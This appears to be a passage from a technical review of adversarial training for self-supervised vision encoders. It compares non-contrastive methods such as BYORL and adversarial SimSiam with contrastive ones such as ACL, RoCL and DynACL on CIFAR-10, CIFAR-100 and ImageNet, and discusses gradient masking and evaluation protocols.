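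The large batches that Gowal and colleagues objected to also add computation to each weight update, and adversarial training adds more by multiplying the number of views of each image. With a batch of 512 images, each view in ACL has 1,022 negative examples, but the network must process 2,048 views per update.

On small images, this burden has been moderate. RoCL, ACL, AdvCL and AIR all used batches of 512 on CIFAR-10, far below the 8,192 that SimCLR can use, and Kim and colleagues found no benefit in going higher. In their 500-epoch runs, robust accuracy was about 37% with a batch of 256, 38.05% with 512 and 34.98% with 1,024. They also found that the best $\lambda$ depends on the batch size, so the drop at 1,024 may be partly due to a poorly chosen $\lambda$.

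Larger networks and images need more memory, which can force a smaller batch size. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* had to reduce the batch size to 128 for the wide network WRN-28-10 because GPU memory was limited. With DynACL, that network reached only 41.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.19% for ResNet-50. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the small batch size, which is plausible, but no experiment varied the batch size on the same network.

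## How is adversarial training built on learning without negative examples?

Gowal and colleagues combined adversarial training with BYOL and called their method BYORL, for "Bootstrap Your Own Robust Latents". They wanted to avoid the large batches of contrastive learning, but on CIFAR-10 they used batches of 512, the same size as RoCL and ACL. So their experiments do not show whether BYORL works with smaller batches.

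### BYORL's attack and training loss

BYORL keeps BYOL's two networks. Write $P_\theta(v)=q_\theta(g_\theta(f_\theta(v)))$ for the online network's prediction from view $v$, and $T_\xi(v')=g_\xi(f_\xi(v'))$ for the target network's output for view $v'$. At each training step, the program makes two views of an image and passes $v'$ through the target network unchanged. It then looks for the perturbation of $v$ that makes the prediction least similar to that output:

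$$\delta^\star=\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(P_\theta(v+\delta),\,T_\xi(v')\big).$$

PGD approximates the answer. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the update is

$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta^k}\,\mathrm{sim}(P_\theta(v+\delta^{k}),\,T_\xi(v'))\big)\Big).$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would raise the similarity, but the objective calls for a minus.) Call the final perturbation $\hat\delta$. The program now changes the online weights $\theta$ to lower

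$$\mathcal{L}(v,v')=2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(P_\theta(v+\hat\delta),\,T_\xi(v')\big).$$

This is BYOL's own loss with an attacked view on the online side, and the attack raises it by lowering the similarity.

Gowal and colleagues also swap the views. The program runs a second attack, this time on $v'$, again through the online network, with the target network's output for the clean $v$ as the reference. The full loss is

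$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sym}}(v,v')=\mathcal{L}(v,v')+\mathcal{L}(v',v).$$

After the weight update, the target weights $\xi$ move slightly towards $\theta$, as in BYOL.

Qi and Shah note in their comparison of methods that RoCL, ACL and AdvCL add a loss on clean views, but BYORL does not. During training, BYORL therefore passes clean views only through its target network, never through its online network.

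Each attack in BYORL takes 40 steps, because Gowal and colleagues found that weaker training attacks led to gradient masking. BYORL runs two attacks per image, so even without negative examples it needs 80 forward and backward passes before each weight update, compared with ten in ACL.

### Why the attack goes through the online network

The attack could instead perturb the view that enters the target network. Gowal and colleagues tried this and found training less stable, which they attribute to batch normalisation. The online network would then receive only clean images, so its batch statistics would not represent attacked ones. ACL's results make this plausible, since its encoder had almost no robustness when it used the batch-normalisation parameters for clean images.

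Attacking the target side may cause a second problem. The online network would have to predict a disturbed output from a clean view. It would not be trained to produce the right output from a disturbed view, which a robust encoder has to do.

### Why attacks add pressure towards collapse

Gowal and colleagues also considered passing both the clean and the attacked version of a view through the online network. The loss would then reward agreement between the two predictions as well as agreement with the target network. They found that the new term increased the risk of collapse. A robust encoder should give the same output with and without the perturbation, but a network that predicts the same vector for every image also does this, so it satisfies the term perfectly.

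The target network's outputs are fixed during a weight update and differ between images, so a constant prediction cannot match them all. The extra term has no fixed target if gradients flow through both predictions, because each can then move towards the other. SimSiam without its stop-gradient has the same weakness, and in Chen and He's experiment its loss quickly fell to −1, the lowest possible value.

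BYORL's actual loss also has its minimum at a constant output. If both networks give every image the same vector, the similarity is always 1 and the loss is 0, with or without an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a useful encoder has a similarity of 0.9 on clean pairs and 0.3 under attack. Its loss is 0.2 without the attack and 1.4 with it, so collapsing to a constant output would reduce the loss seven times as much under attack.

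In SimCLR, which uses negative examples, a constant output gives a loss of $\log(1023)\approx 6.93$ on a batch of 512 images, and an attack cannot change that loss either. Collapse to a constant output therefore raises the loss as long as the encoder, under attack, finds a view's partner more reliably than random guessing. If the attack is strong enough to push the loss above 6.93, collapse would lower the loss even with negative examples.

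BYOL relies on how it updates its weights to avoid collapse, so the value of the loss alone doesn't determine whether it collapses. Grill and colleagues argued that discarding information about a view cannot reduce the error of an ideal predictor. Adversarial training weakens that argument because the attack computes its perturbation after the predictor's weights are set. The attack can therefore move the prediction far from the target, and a constant prediction may then have a smaller error.

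This incentive can also affect individual features. If an attacker can easily reverse a feature, the online network may lower its loss by ignoring it, and the target network then gradually loses the feature too. Some of this is desirable, since a robust encoder should ignore fragile features, but BYORL's loss has no term that penalises ignoring too many.

Fang, He and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this pressure in *3SAT*, a later method based on BYOL. Training collapsed when they aligned unaugmented images with their attacked versions, unless they phased in the adversarial term gradually. Collapse is a practical risk even without attacks. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) links it to model size and reports that SimSiam recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when continual learning replaced the usual repeated passes over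 a fixed dataset.

BYORL's clean accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10 shows that it did not collapse. Its designers avoided the riskiest loss, but other safeguards are possible. Bardes and colleagues found that adding VICReg's variance term to ordinary BYOL and SimSiam stabilised training. The term raised BYOL's accuracy by 0.9 points when training lasted 100 epochs and by 0.2 points when it lasted 1,000. In BYORL, such a term would penalise a constant output directly, without negative examples.

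Collapse also makes robustness harder to measure without labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, point out that the distance an attack moves a representation means little by itself, because encoders differ in how far apart they place images. They propose comparing it with the distances between random pairs of images and reporting the share of pairs that are no further apart. A constant encoder gets the worst possible score, 100%, because all its distances are zero.

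Another of their measures, breakaway risk, is the probability that an attacked image lands closer to some other image than to its own clean version. A constant encoder gets the best possible score, zero, because all the distances are equal. A low breakaway risk therefore doesn't prove that an encoder is useful. Accuracy on clean images reveals the failure, because a classifier that receives the same input for every image can only guess.

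### Results on CIFAR-10, and the comparison with pseudo-labelling

For their main experiments, Gowal and colleagues used ResNet-34 with its layers widened two or four times. They trained for 1,000 epochs on 32 Google TPU cores, which took about 19 hours for the narrower network and three days for the wider one. Some runs added 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. After this training, Gowal and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on attacked images.

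The best-known result uses an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 limits the change to each pixel value. An attacker who changes all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 443/255, nearly three and a half times the $\ell_2$ budget, so results under the two budgets can't be compared.

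| Budget | Unlabelled images | Network width | Labels used | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra | ×4 | 100% | 93.01 | 77.61 |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra | ×4 | 1% | – | 75.50 |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | CIFAR-10 only | ×2 | 1% | – | 65.43 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra | ×4 | 100% | 84.96 | 52.75 |
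| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 only | ×2 | 100% | 80.80 | 43.24 |

(Gowal and colleagues do not state the training images for the 52.75% figure. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone stayed below 44%, so the extra images must have been included.)

The 77.61% exceeded the best earlier result at this $\ell_2$ budget, 72.91%, from a method that used all the labels. BYORL still exceeded 72.91% with 1% of the labels (500 images), but only when it used the extra unlabelled images. Without them, its accuracy with 500 labels was 65.43%, below the 69.24% of a model trained with every label.

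Gowal and colleagues also widened the network when they added the images, so the ten-point difference has two possible causes. The images are the more likely cause, because at the $\ell_\infty$ budget, widening the network from two to four times the base width without extra images barely changed robust accuracy, from 43.24% to 43.19%.

Their test attack was much like AutoAttack, but it replaced FAB with an attack on each wrong class. They also plotted the loss around four random test images for each budget and found mostly smooth surfaces. These checks make it unlikely that gradient masking explains the results.

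The main alternative was pseudo-labelling, then the leading way to train a robust classifier with few labels. It first trains an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled images and uses its predictions as labels for the unlabelled ones. It then runs supervised adversarial training on all the images. When labels are scarce, the first classifier makes many mistakes, and the second is trained on those mistakes. BYORL trains its encoder without labels, so a shortage of labels affects only the linear classifier.

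The experiments fit this account. With 1% of the labels, BYORL matched or beat pseudo-labelling with 10–20%, and was up to twice as accurate. Its accuracy peaked with 5% of the labels. It was ahead of pseudo-labelling throughout at the $\ell_2$ budget, but at 8/255 it fell a few points behind when labels were plentiful. These results therefore give no reason to prefer BYORL to ordinary adversarial training at the standard budget when every image is labelled.

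The figure of 500 labels leaves out the labels for 1,024 separate validation images. Both methods measured accuracy on these images to decide when to stop training. Gowal and colleagues say that BYORL's linear classifiers hardly needed this step because they did not overfit much, so the effect on BYORL is probably small.

### Where the robustness comes from, and how it transfers

In the $\ell_2$ experiments, training the linear classifier on clean images instead of attacked ones lowered robust accuracy only from 77.61% to 77.09%. A classifier trained on attacked images over an ordinary BYOL encoder reached just 0.05%, so the robustness came almost entirely from the encoder. At 8/255, the classifier's training mattered somewhat more, with robust accuracy of 52.75% under adversarial linear evaluation and 50.94% under standard linear evaluation.

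Gowal and colleagues tested whether this robustness carries over to new tasks by freezing encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and fitting linear classifiers for STL-10, whose images they shrank, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For comparison, they did the same with the encoder from pseudo-labelling. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent when 1%, 10% and 100% of the new dataset's labels are available.

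| New dataset and budget | Encoder | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | BYORL | 33.85 | 53.23 | 57.88 |
| | Pseudo-labelling | 37.71 | 42.16 | 53.23 |
| STL-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | BYORL | 24.18 | 36.30 | 37.28 |
| | Pseudo-labelling | 23.47 | 36.52 | 37.79 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | BYORL | 10.09 | 22.51 | 28.24 |
| | Pseudo-labelling | 3.68 | 10.80 | 14.43 |
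| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | BYORL | 5.28 | 10.12 | 14.82 |
| | Pseudo-labelling | 2.18 | 4.88 | 7.21 |

On CIFAR-100, BYORL was about twice as robust in every column or better. On STL-10 the results are mixed. The two encoders tied at 8/255, and pseudo-labelling won at the $\ell_2$ budget with 1% of the labels. (The paper gives BYORL's last STL-10 figure at 8/255 as 37.28% in one place and 37.79% in another, which makes no difference to the tie.)

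The contrast probably arises because nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so features learned by supervised training to separate CIFAR-10's classes remain useful. CIFAR-100 requires distinctions that CIFAR-10's labels don't make. BYORL's advantage in transfer is therefore clearest when the new task differs from the old one, although its robust accuracy of 14.82% on CIFAR-100 is still low. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that models trained directly on CIFAR-100 did much better.

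They also trained BYORL encoders on CIFAR-100 itself. Because it has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, they expected BYORL to have a much larger advantage over pseudo-labelling there. But the pattern was similar, and BYORL again struggled at 8/255. They suspected that matching two strongly augmented views becomes too hard when the attack is this strong.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50 at four times its usual width, trained it for 300 epochs with batches of 1,024, and set a smaller $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 45.44% with all the labels, 41.58% with 10% and 31.57% with 1%. Clean accuracy fell from 65.14% to 47.07% over the same range. As on CIFAR-10, training the linear classifier adversarially added little robustness. With 1% of the labels, a classifier trained on clean images was slightly more robust, at 31.99%.

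Gowal and colleagues cite 39.7% for standard supervised adversarial training and 47.00% for the best method at the time. The first figure probably understates BYORL's lead, because the supervised model was tested against a weaker PGD attack, though differences in architecture may also have contributed.

The run shows that label-free adversarial training can work at ImageNet's scale, which Xu and colleagues did not attempt with full ACL. Greater computing power, rather than dropping negative examples, may have made this possible, since Gowal and colleagues had 128 TPU cores while Xu and colleagues were planning for four GPUs.

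### Attacking SimSiam directly

SimSiam has no separate target network, which makes an adversarial version even simpler to write down. Kim, Ha and colleagues use one as a baseline and call it "naïve adversarial training applied in SimSiam". PGD perturbs one view to raise SimSiam's loss, and the network then learns from the result. Let $\tilde p_1$ and $\tilde z_1$ be the predictor's and the projection head's outputs for the attacked view $t(x)+\delta$, and $p_2$ and $z_2$ those for the clean view $t'(x)$. The most direct form of the objective is

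$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\tfrac12 D\big(\tilde p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)\big)+\tfrac12 D\big(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(\tilde z_1)\big)\Big].$$

Kim, Ha and colleagues write out the attack but not the loss used to update the weights, so the outer part of this formula is the natural interpretation of their method, not a quotation.

The first term equals BYORL's loss, up to a constant and a scale factor, when the target weights are set equal to the current ones. In the second term, which BYORL lacks, the attacked view is the fixed target, and the network must predict that view's disturbed output from the clean view. Gowal and colleagues rejected this arrangement for BYORL. Their objection about batch statistics is weaker here because SimSiam's single network also processes attacked images, but half of the loss still rewards the network for reproducing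 the attack's effect.

Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, write the stop-gradient into the SimSiam loss explicitly, while Kim, Ha and colleagues mention it only in the text. If the stop-gradient stays active during the attack, PGD receives gradients from only the first term of the loss. If it is removed for the attack, both terms guide the perturbation. The published description does not make clear which version they ran.

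The baseline used a ResNet-18 trained for 800 epochs with batches of 512 and ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. BYORL used four times as many PGD steps and a much larger network. The baseline did not collapse, as shown by its 71.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in standard linear evaluation. It is a fair test of simply attacking SimSiam's loss, but a poor guide to how robust a carefully designed non-contrastive method can be.

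### Clustering instead of negative examples

SwAV also avoids comparing pairs of images. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), it compares each view with learned reference vectors called prototypes to produce a code that describes the view's cluster assignment. The network then learns to predict one view's code from the other view's representation. An adversarial version could perturb a view to make this prediction fail.

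*Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou, 2022) introduced SwARo, an adversarial method that uses clustering but resembles SwAV mainly in name. SwARo groups the images with k-means and pairs each image with a randomly chosen one from the batch. If the two are in different clusters, the attack moves the first towards the second, and otherwise it pushes them apart. Both the attack and the weight update use SimCLR's loss, so SwARo is a contrastive method and provides no evidence about training without negative examples.

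In *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2026) also use clusters to guide attacks. They start from a pre-trained encoder and recompute the cluster centres at every epoch of a second, adversarial stage.

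## How large is the measured gap in robustness, and how far can it be trusted?

Kim, Ha and colleagues compared two methods from each family on CIFAR-10. Every encoder was a ResNet-18, and every training attack was untargeted, with a budget of 8/255. They reimplemented BYORL because it had no official code. The table gives accuracy under standard linear evaluation.

| Method | Family | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
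|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | Contrastive | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
| RoCL | Contrastive | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
| SimSiam | Non-contrastive | 71.78 | 32.28 | 24.41 |
| BYORL (reimplemented) | Non-contrastive | 72.65 | 16.20 | 0.01 |

Whether a method uses negative examples is a poor guide to its score in this table. Under PGD, the contrastive methods RoCL and ACL lead the non-contrastive SimSiam by 10.61 and 7.09 points. Under AutoAttack, RoCL's score falls by almost 16 points and its lead shrinks to 2.78, while ACL's score falls by 3.40 and its lead grows to 11.56. The two contrastive methods are then 8.78 points apart, about three times the gap between RoCL and SimSiam, and the two non-contrastive methods are 24.40 points apart.

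More PGD steps would probably not have exposed RoCL's weakness. The test used 20 steps, and RoCL's designers had found that increasing the number to 100 barely lowered its score. Kim, Ha and colleagues also tried three other attacks, under which SimSiam scored 8 to 15 points below RoCL. Both methods had higher accuracy under all three attacks than under AutoAttack, so the AutoAttack figures are the better estimates of robustness.

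Part of SimSiam's remaining gap to RoCL comes from its lower accuracy on unattacked images. Of the images that each model classifies correctly without an attack, SimSiam still gets 34.0% right under AutoAttack, RoCL 34.8% and ACL 45.0%. On this measure, SimSiam and RoCL are about equally robust, and ACL is more robust than both. The measure slightly favors SimSiam, because the images that a weaker classifier gets right are likely to be easier.

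SimSiam's clean accuracy is an even bigger problem on CIFAR-100, at 24.43% compared with 45.99% for RoCL. Under PGD, SimSiam's robust accuracy was 13.34% and RoCL's was 17.17%. Kim, Ha and colleagues also froze the encoders trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted new classifiers for CIFAR-10, which gave robust accuracies of 11.24% for SimSiam and 18.62% for RoCL. They report no AutoAttack scores for either experiment. RoCL's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank by three-quarters when AutoAttack replaced PGD, so these two gaps in robust accuracy may be overestimates as well.

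### What else differed between the methods

Kim, Ha and colleagues tried to equalise the conditions by using ten steps for every training attack, but several differences remained. They trained RoCL for 1,000 epochs with LARS, an optimiser designed for large batches, but report training their own models for 800 epochs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For ACL on CIFAR-10, they used its designers' published weights, which had been trained with five-step attacks. They trained the linear classifiers for 150 epochs for RoCL, 25 for ACL and 100 for their own method.

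ACL also benefits from its clean pair of views and especially from its separate batch-normalisation parameters. SimSiam could use both without negative examples, so the 11.56 points do not measure what negative examples contribute.

The size of the gap also depends on which contrastive methods are included. Kim, Ha and colleagues left out AdvCL, saying that it needs a network trained with ImageNet's labels, although AdvCL's main result used a clustering network trained without them. AdvCL's published AutoAttack score of 42.57% would have put the best contrastive method 18 points ahead of SimSiam, but much of the increase in the gap would come from full-image attacks and pseudo-labels rather than negative examples.

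Kim, Ha and colleagues give no standard deviations, but other groups have tested the same contrastive methods with the same protocol, budget and type of network. RoCL's AutoAttack accuracy was 26.12% in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* and 28.38% in the AdvCL experiments. ACL's was 37.62% and 39.13% in the same two sources, and 37.39% in the AIR experiments. Scores for one method therefore vary by two or three points between laboratories, which is about as much as the 2.78-point gap between RoCL and SimSiam. ACL's lead over SimSiam is much larger than that variation.

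Some of this variation comes from the linear classifier alone. Kim, Ha and colleagues used ACL's published weights, as did the AIR experiments, yet the two AutoAttack scores differ by 1.42 points. ACL's designers had measured only 30.31% in standard linear evaluation, even though they used PGD, a weaker attack that normally gives higher scores. Their figure is most likely lower because they trained the classifier differently.

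### Why BYORL scored 41% in one paper and almost nothing in another

The 0.01% for BYORL conflicts with the original experiments. Gowal and colleagues trained BYORL on CIFAR-10 alone at the same budget and tested it with attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. A ResNet-34 at its base width reached 41.30% robust accuracy and 78.02% clean accuracy. Doubling the width raised these to 43.24% and 80.80%, and doubling it again changed little.

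Their linear classifiers were normally trained on attacked images, so the fairer comparison is with the reimplementation's score of 4.49% in adversarial linear evaluation, which is still almost 37 points lower.

Gowal and colleagues also trained the double-width network against attacks of different strengths. AutoPGD is the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training attack | Steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
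|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5 | 85.26 | 1.05 |
| PGD | 10 | 81.44 | 37.88 |
| PGD | 20 | 80.29 | 42.58 |
| PGD | 40 | 79.60 | 43.41 |
| AutoPGD | 10 | 80.49 | 40.59 |
| AutoPGD | 20 | 80.53 | 43.27 |
| AutoPGD | 40 | 80.47 | 43.64 |
| AutoPGD | 60 | 80.69 | 43.64 |

Going from five PGD steps to ten added almost 37 points, while going from 20 to 40 added less than one. A better search also helped at the same number of steps, since AutoPGD with ten steps beat PGD with ten by 2.71 points. (The 40-step AutoPGD run has the same settings as the 43.24% run in the comparison of widths, which suggests that differences of about 0.4 points are noise.)

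Gowal and colleagues attribute the failure of weak training attacks to gradient masking. During training, the network only has to resist the perturbations that PGD finds. If PGD takes only five steps, the network can lower its loss without becoming robust by making the loss so irregular around each image that the gradient leads PGD to a harmless perturbation. The test attacks still find harmful perturbations because they use up to 200 steps, restart from up to 20 random points, and include a search that doesn't use gradients.

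The table fits this account but does not prove it, because it has no scores under a weak test attack. The five-step perturbations might instead have been too mild to be useful for training, in which case the encoder would also fail against weak attacks. The five-step run's high clean accuracy of 85.26% is compatible with either explanation. The reimplementation gives more direct evidence of masking, because its accuracy fell from 16.20% under PGD to 0.01% under AutoAttack, and in adversarial linear evaluation it fell from 27.24% to 4.49%.

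Gowal and colleagues concluded that learning robust representations needs stronger training attacks than supervised adversarial training usually does. This conclusion may apply only to BYORL's loss and views. ACL's published weights were trained with five-step attacks and reached 36–39% under AutoAttack. Fang and colleagues also used five steps for 3SAT, which is built on BYOL but attacks unaugmented images.

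Kim, Ha and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the original because they used ten PGD steps instead of 40 and a smaller network. In the original ablations, cutting PGD from 40 steps to ten lowered accuracy by 5.53 points, and halving the network's width lowered it by 1.94. Going from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 may lower it by a few more points, since that change lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.81 and 4.29 points in Seo and colleagues' experiments with two other methods.

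Together these losses would leave the reimplementation with roughly 32–34% in adversarial linear evaluation, but it reached only 4.49%. Kim, Ha and colleagues cite the 37.88% that the original reached with ten steps, so the number of steps cannot fully explain the gap. The two sets of experiments also differed in several other ways.

| Setting | Gowal and colleagues | Kim, Ha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
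| Encoder | ResNet-34, one to four times base width | ResNet-18 |
| Default training attack | 40 steps, adjustable step size | 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Optimiser | LARS, learning rate 2 | SGD, learning rate 0.05 |
| Length of training | 1,000 epochs | 800 epochs |
| Hardware sharing each batch of 512 | 32 TPU cores | Two GPUs |
| Image preparation | Cropping, flipping, colour changes | Settings from a software library, without pixel normalisation |

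The reimplementation's optimiser is not completely certain, because Kim, Ha and colleagues write that they kept the library's CIFAR-10 settings for BYORL apart from normalisation, but also that they trained every model with SGD for 800 epochs. The hardware could also affect the results through batch normalisation. Unless the processors share their statistics, each one computes them from only its own part of the batch, which is 16 images in the original and 256 in the reimplementation.

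The losses from each change need not add up. In the original ablation, robustness appeared suddenly between five and ten steps. With a smaller network and a different optimiser, the threshold might lie above ten steps, in which case the reimplementation used too few. Repeating the run with 20 or 40 steps would test this, but Kim, Ha and colleagues report no such run and describe the original's computing needs as extraordinary.

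The reimplementation's low clean accuracy suggests that something else went wrong too. The original five-step encoder lost its robustness but was very accurate on clean images. The reimplementation was neither robust nor highly accurate, with 72.65% clean accuracy in standard linear evaluation and 54.01% in adversarial linear evaluation. The pattern recurred on the CIFAR-5 dataset, where BYOL with the same kind of attack scored 4.34% under PGD and SimSiam scored 36.53%. The code worked at least partly, since the reimplementation reached 22.01% under AutoAttack once it used targeted attacks.

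The most likely explanation is that BYORL is sensitive to its training settings and the reimplementation used a combination that fails. The 0.01% result shows that a BYOL-based method can fail completely with an ordinary ten-step attack. It should not be used to compare families, because it does not show how BYORL performs with the settings its designers chose.

### How the evaluation protocol changes the ranking

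All the scores in the side-by-side table come from standard linear evaluation. RobustSSL, an online benchmark for robust self-supervised learning, has a separate leaderboard for each of the three protocols and uses AutoAttack for all of them. The next table, which gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, shows why a ranking under one protocol is not enough. Its scores come from *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, except those for DynACL-AIR, which Fang and colleagues list and which match the original results.

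| Method | Standard linear (%) | Adversarial linear (%) | Adversarial full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 37.46 | 37.28 | 48.58 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 42.57 | 42.54 | 49.97 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DynACL-AIR | 45.17 | 46.01 | 50.60 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |

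The strongest and weakest contrastive methods differ by 19.05 points in standard linear evaluation, 16.32 in adversarial linear evaluation and 5.58 after full fine-tuning. Supervised adversarial training scores highest in both linear evaluations, but four of the contrastive methods beat it after full fine-tuning. ACL and the version of AdvCL that doesn't use ImageNet are tied in standard linear evaluation, but ACL leads by 3.63 points in adversarial linear evaluation, where the classifier is trained on attacked images.

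Even the ranking of two versions of one method can depend on how they are evaluated. DynACL++, which adds a short stage of adversarial training on pseudo-labels to DynACL, was more accurate than DynACL in standard linear evaluation (46.46%) and adversarial linear evaluation (47.95%), but slightly less accurate after full fine-tuning (50.31%).

The protocol also changes how the two families compare. When Kim, Ha and colleagues trained SimSiam's classifier on attacked images, its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 24.41% to 31.44%. This is higher than RoCL's 29.69% in the table, although different groups measured the two scores. The original BYORL score of 41.30% is about the same as ACL's 40.91%.

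BYORL had the advantage of a deeper network and eight times as many attack steps in this second comparison, and its representation had 2,048 entries even at base width, compared with 512 in a standard ResNet-18. Subtracting two to four points for the network would still leave it near ACL and well ahead of RoCL. DynACL is 4.42 points ahead of BYORL even before that correction, but it combines contrastive and non-contrastive methods: it keeps negative examples and uses the stop-gradient and slowly updated second network from BYOL. In the DynACL paper's ablation, most of the improvement came from changing the augmentation and loss weights during training.

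Kim, Ha and colleagues report no full fine-tuning scores for BYORL or SimSiam. Full fine-tuning would probably narrow the gap between contrastive and non-contrastive methods, since it narrowed the gap between RoCL and ACL from 11.50 points to 4.44.

### Checking the contrastive scores against the original papers

RoCL looked much stronger in its original paper, where Kim, Tack and Hwang tested it with PGD. It scored 47.69% in adversarial linear evaluation, compared with 44.50% for supervised adversarial training. In the AutoAttack table above, RoCL is 17 points behind supervised training under the same protocol. Under PGD, standard adversarial fine-tuning of the full network scored only 40.77%, below linear evaluation, but in the AutoAttack table full fine-tuning is 15 points better than linear evaluation. The fine-tuning recipes differed, but a reversal this large suggests that PGD overestimates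 the robustness of RoCL's frozen encoder.

The "without ImageNet" row probably understates AdvCL's performance. The DynACL experiments replaced AdvCL's ImageNet-trained clustering network with one trained on CIFAR-10 images, to keep extra data out of the comparison. This lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 5.11 points and clean accuracy from 80.85% to 73.23%. In a similar ablation in the AdvCL paper, PGD accuracy hardly changed and clean accuracy was still 80.34%. Poor tuning may therefore explain more of the drop than the missing ImageNet data.

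Supervised baselines also vary. Under standard linear evaluation with AutoAttack, supervised adversarial training scored 42.22% in the AdvCL experiments and 46.23% in the DynACL experiments, which used carefully tuned settings. AdvCL itself scored 42.57%, slightly above the first baseline and clearly below the second, so whether training without labels had caught up with supervised training in 2021 depends on the baseline.

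Authors also introduce errors when they copy scores from earlier papers. Fang and colleagues list RoCL at 8.72% in adversarial linear evaluation on CIFAR-10. The DynACL experiments give 29.69% for that setting, and 8.72% is RoCL's score on CIFAR-100 under standard linear evaluation. Fang and colleagues also credit Gowal and colleagues with a method called TAROSS, but the 36.39% they list for it is the score of SimSiam with the targeted attacks of Kim, Ha and colleagues. A reader could mistake that figure for a result of BYORL.

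### Benchmark figures from 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Seo and colleagues tested several newer methods, including their own, CGACL, again with ResNet-18 and standard linear evaluation. DeACL first trains an ordinary encoder and then a robust one. DynACL-AIR++ is DynACL++ with the AIR penalty. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | ImageNet-100, PGD (%) | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack (%) |
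|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 53.95 | 45.31 | 27.16 | 17.40 |
| DynACL | 48.48 | 45.56 | 16.26 | 11.18 |
| DynACL++ | 49.37 | 47.05 | 22.66 | 19.42 |
| DynACL-AIR++ | 49.01 | 47.12 | 21.64 | 18.92 |
| CGACL | 54.09 | 50.09 | 31.91 | 23.90 |

PGD gives misleading rankings. On CIFAR-10, DeACL scores more than five points above DynACL and level with CGACL under PGD, but under AutoAttack it is level with DynACL and almost five points below CGACL. On ImageNet-100, DeACL is more robust than DynACL++ under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack.

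Random variation is small by comparison. The standard deviations of the CIFAR-10 AutoAttack scores range from 0.01 to 0.45 points, though none is available for DeACL, and DynACL's 45.56% is within about half a point of the original 45.04%. The choice of network has a much larger effect. Across six architectures on CIFAR-10, CGACL's AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 35.71% with a small vision transformer to 51.90% with ResNet-34, while its lead over DeACL on the same network never exceeded 4.78 points. A difference of a few points between a contrastive and a non-contrastive method is therefore weak evidence about the methods if they were tested on different networks.

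Seo and colleagues included neither BYORL nor an adversarial version of SimSiam, so their benchmark does not directly update the comparison between families. The closest substitute is 3SAT, which has a reported score of 49.73% on CIFAR-10 under the same protocol and test attack, within half a point of CGACL's score.

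## Why might an attack without negative examples teach the model less?

Kim, Ha and colleagues attribute SimSiam's low robustness to the attack used in its training. Without negative examples, almost any movement away from the partner view raises the loss, so the attacked view may end up at what they call a "random position" rather than near another class's decision boundary, where a supervised attack would push it.

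They support this with a two-dimensional map of representations from three CIFAR-10 classes. Images from an untargeted attack lie close to clean images and far from the class boundaries, while images from a targeted attack, which is aimed at another image, lie near the boundaries. The map covers only a few examples, and the encoder that produced it was trained with targeted attacks. More importantly, the map includes no contrastive attack, so it can't show whether negative examples move attacked images closer to a boundary.

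### The direction of a contrastive attack

The gradient of the loss shows what negative examples add. Let $z$ be the representation of the attacked view, $p$ that of its partner and $n_1,\dots,n_K$ those of the negative examples, all scaled to length 1. SimCLR's loss for this view is

$$L=-\frac{z\cdot p}{\tau}+\log\Big(e^{z\cdot p/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z\cdot n_k/\tau}\Big).$$

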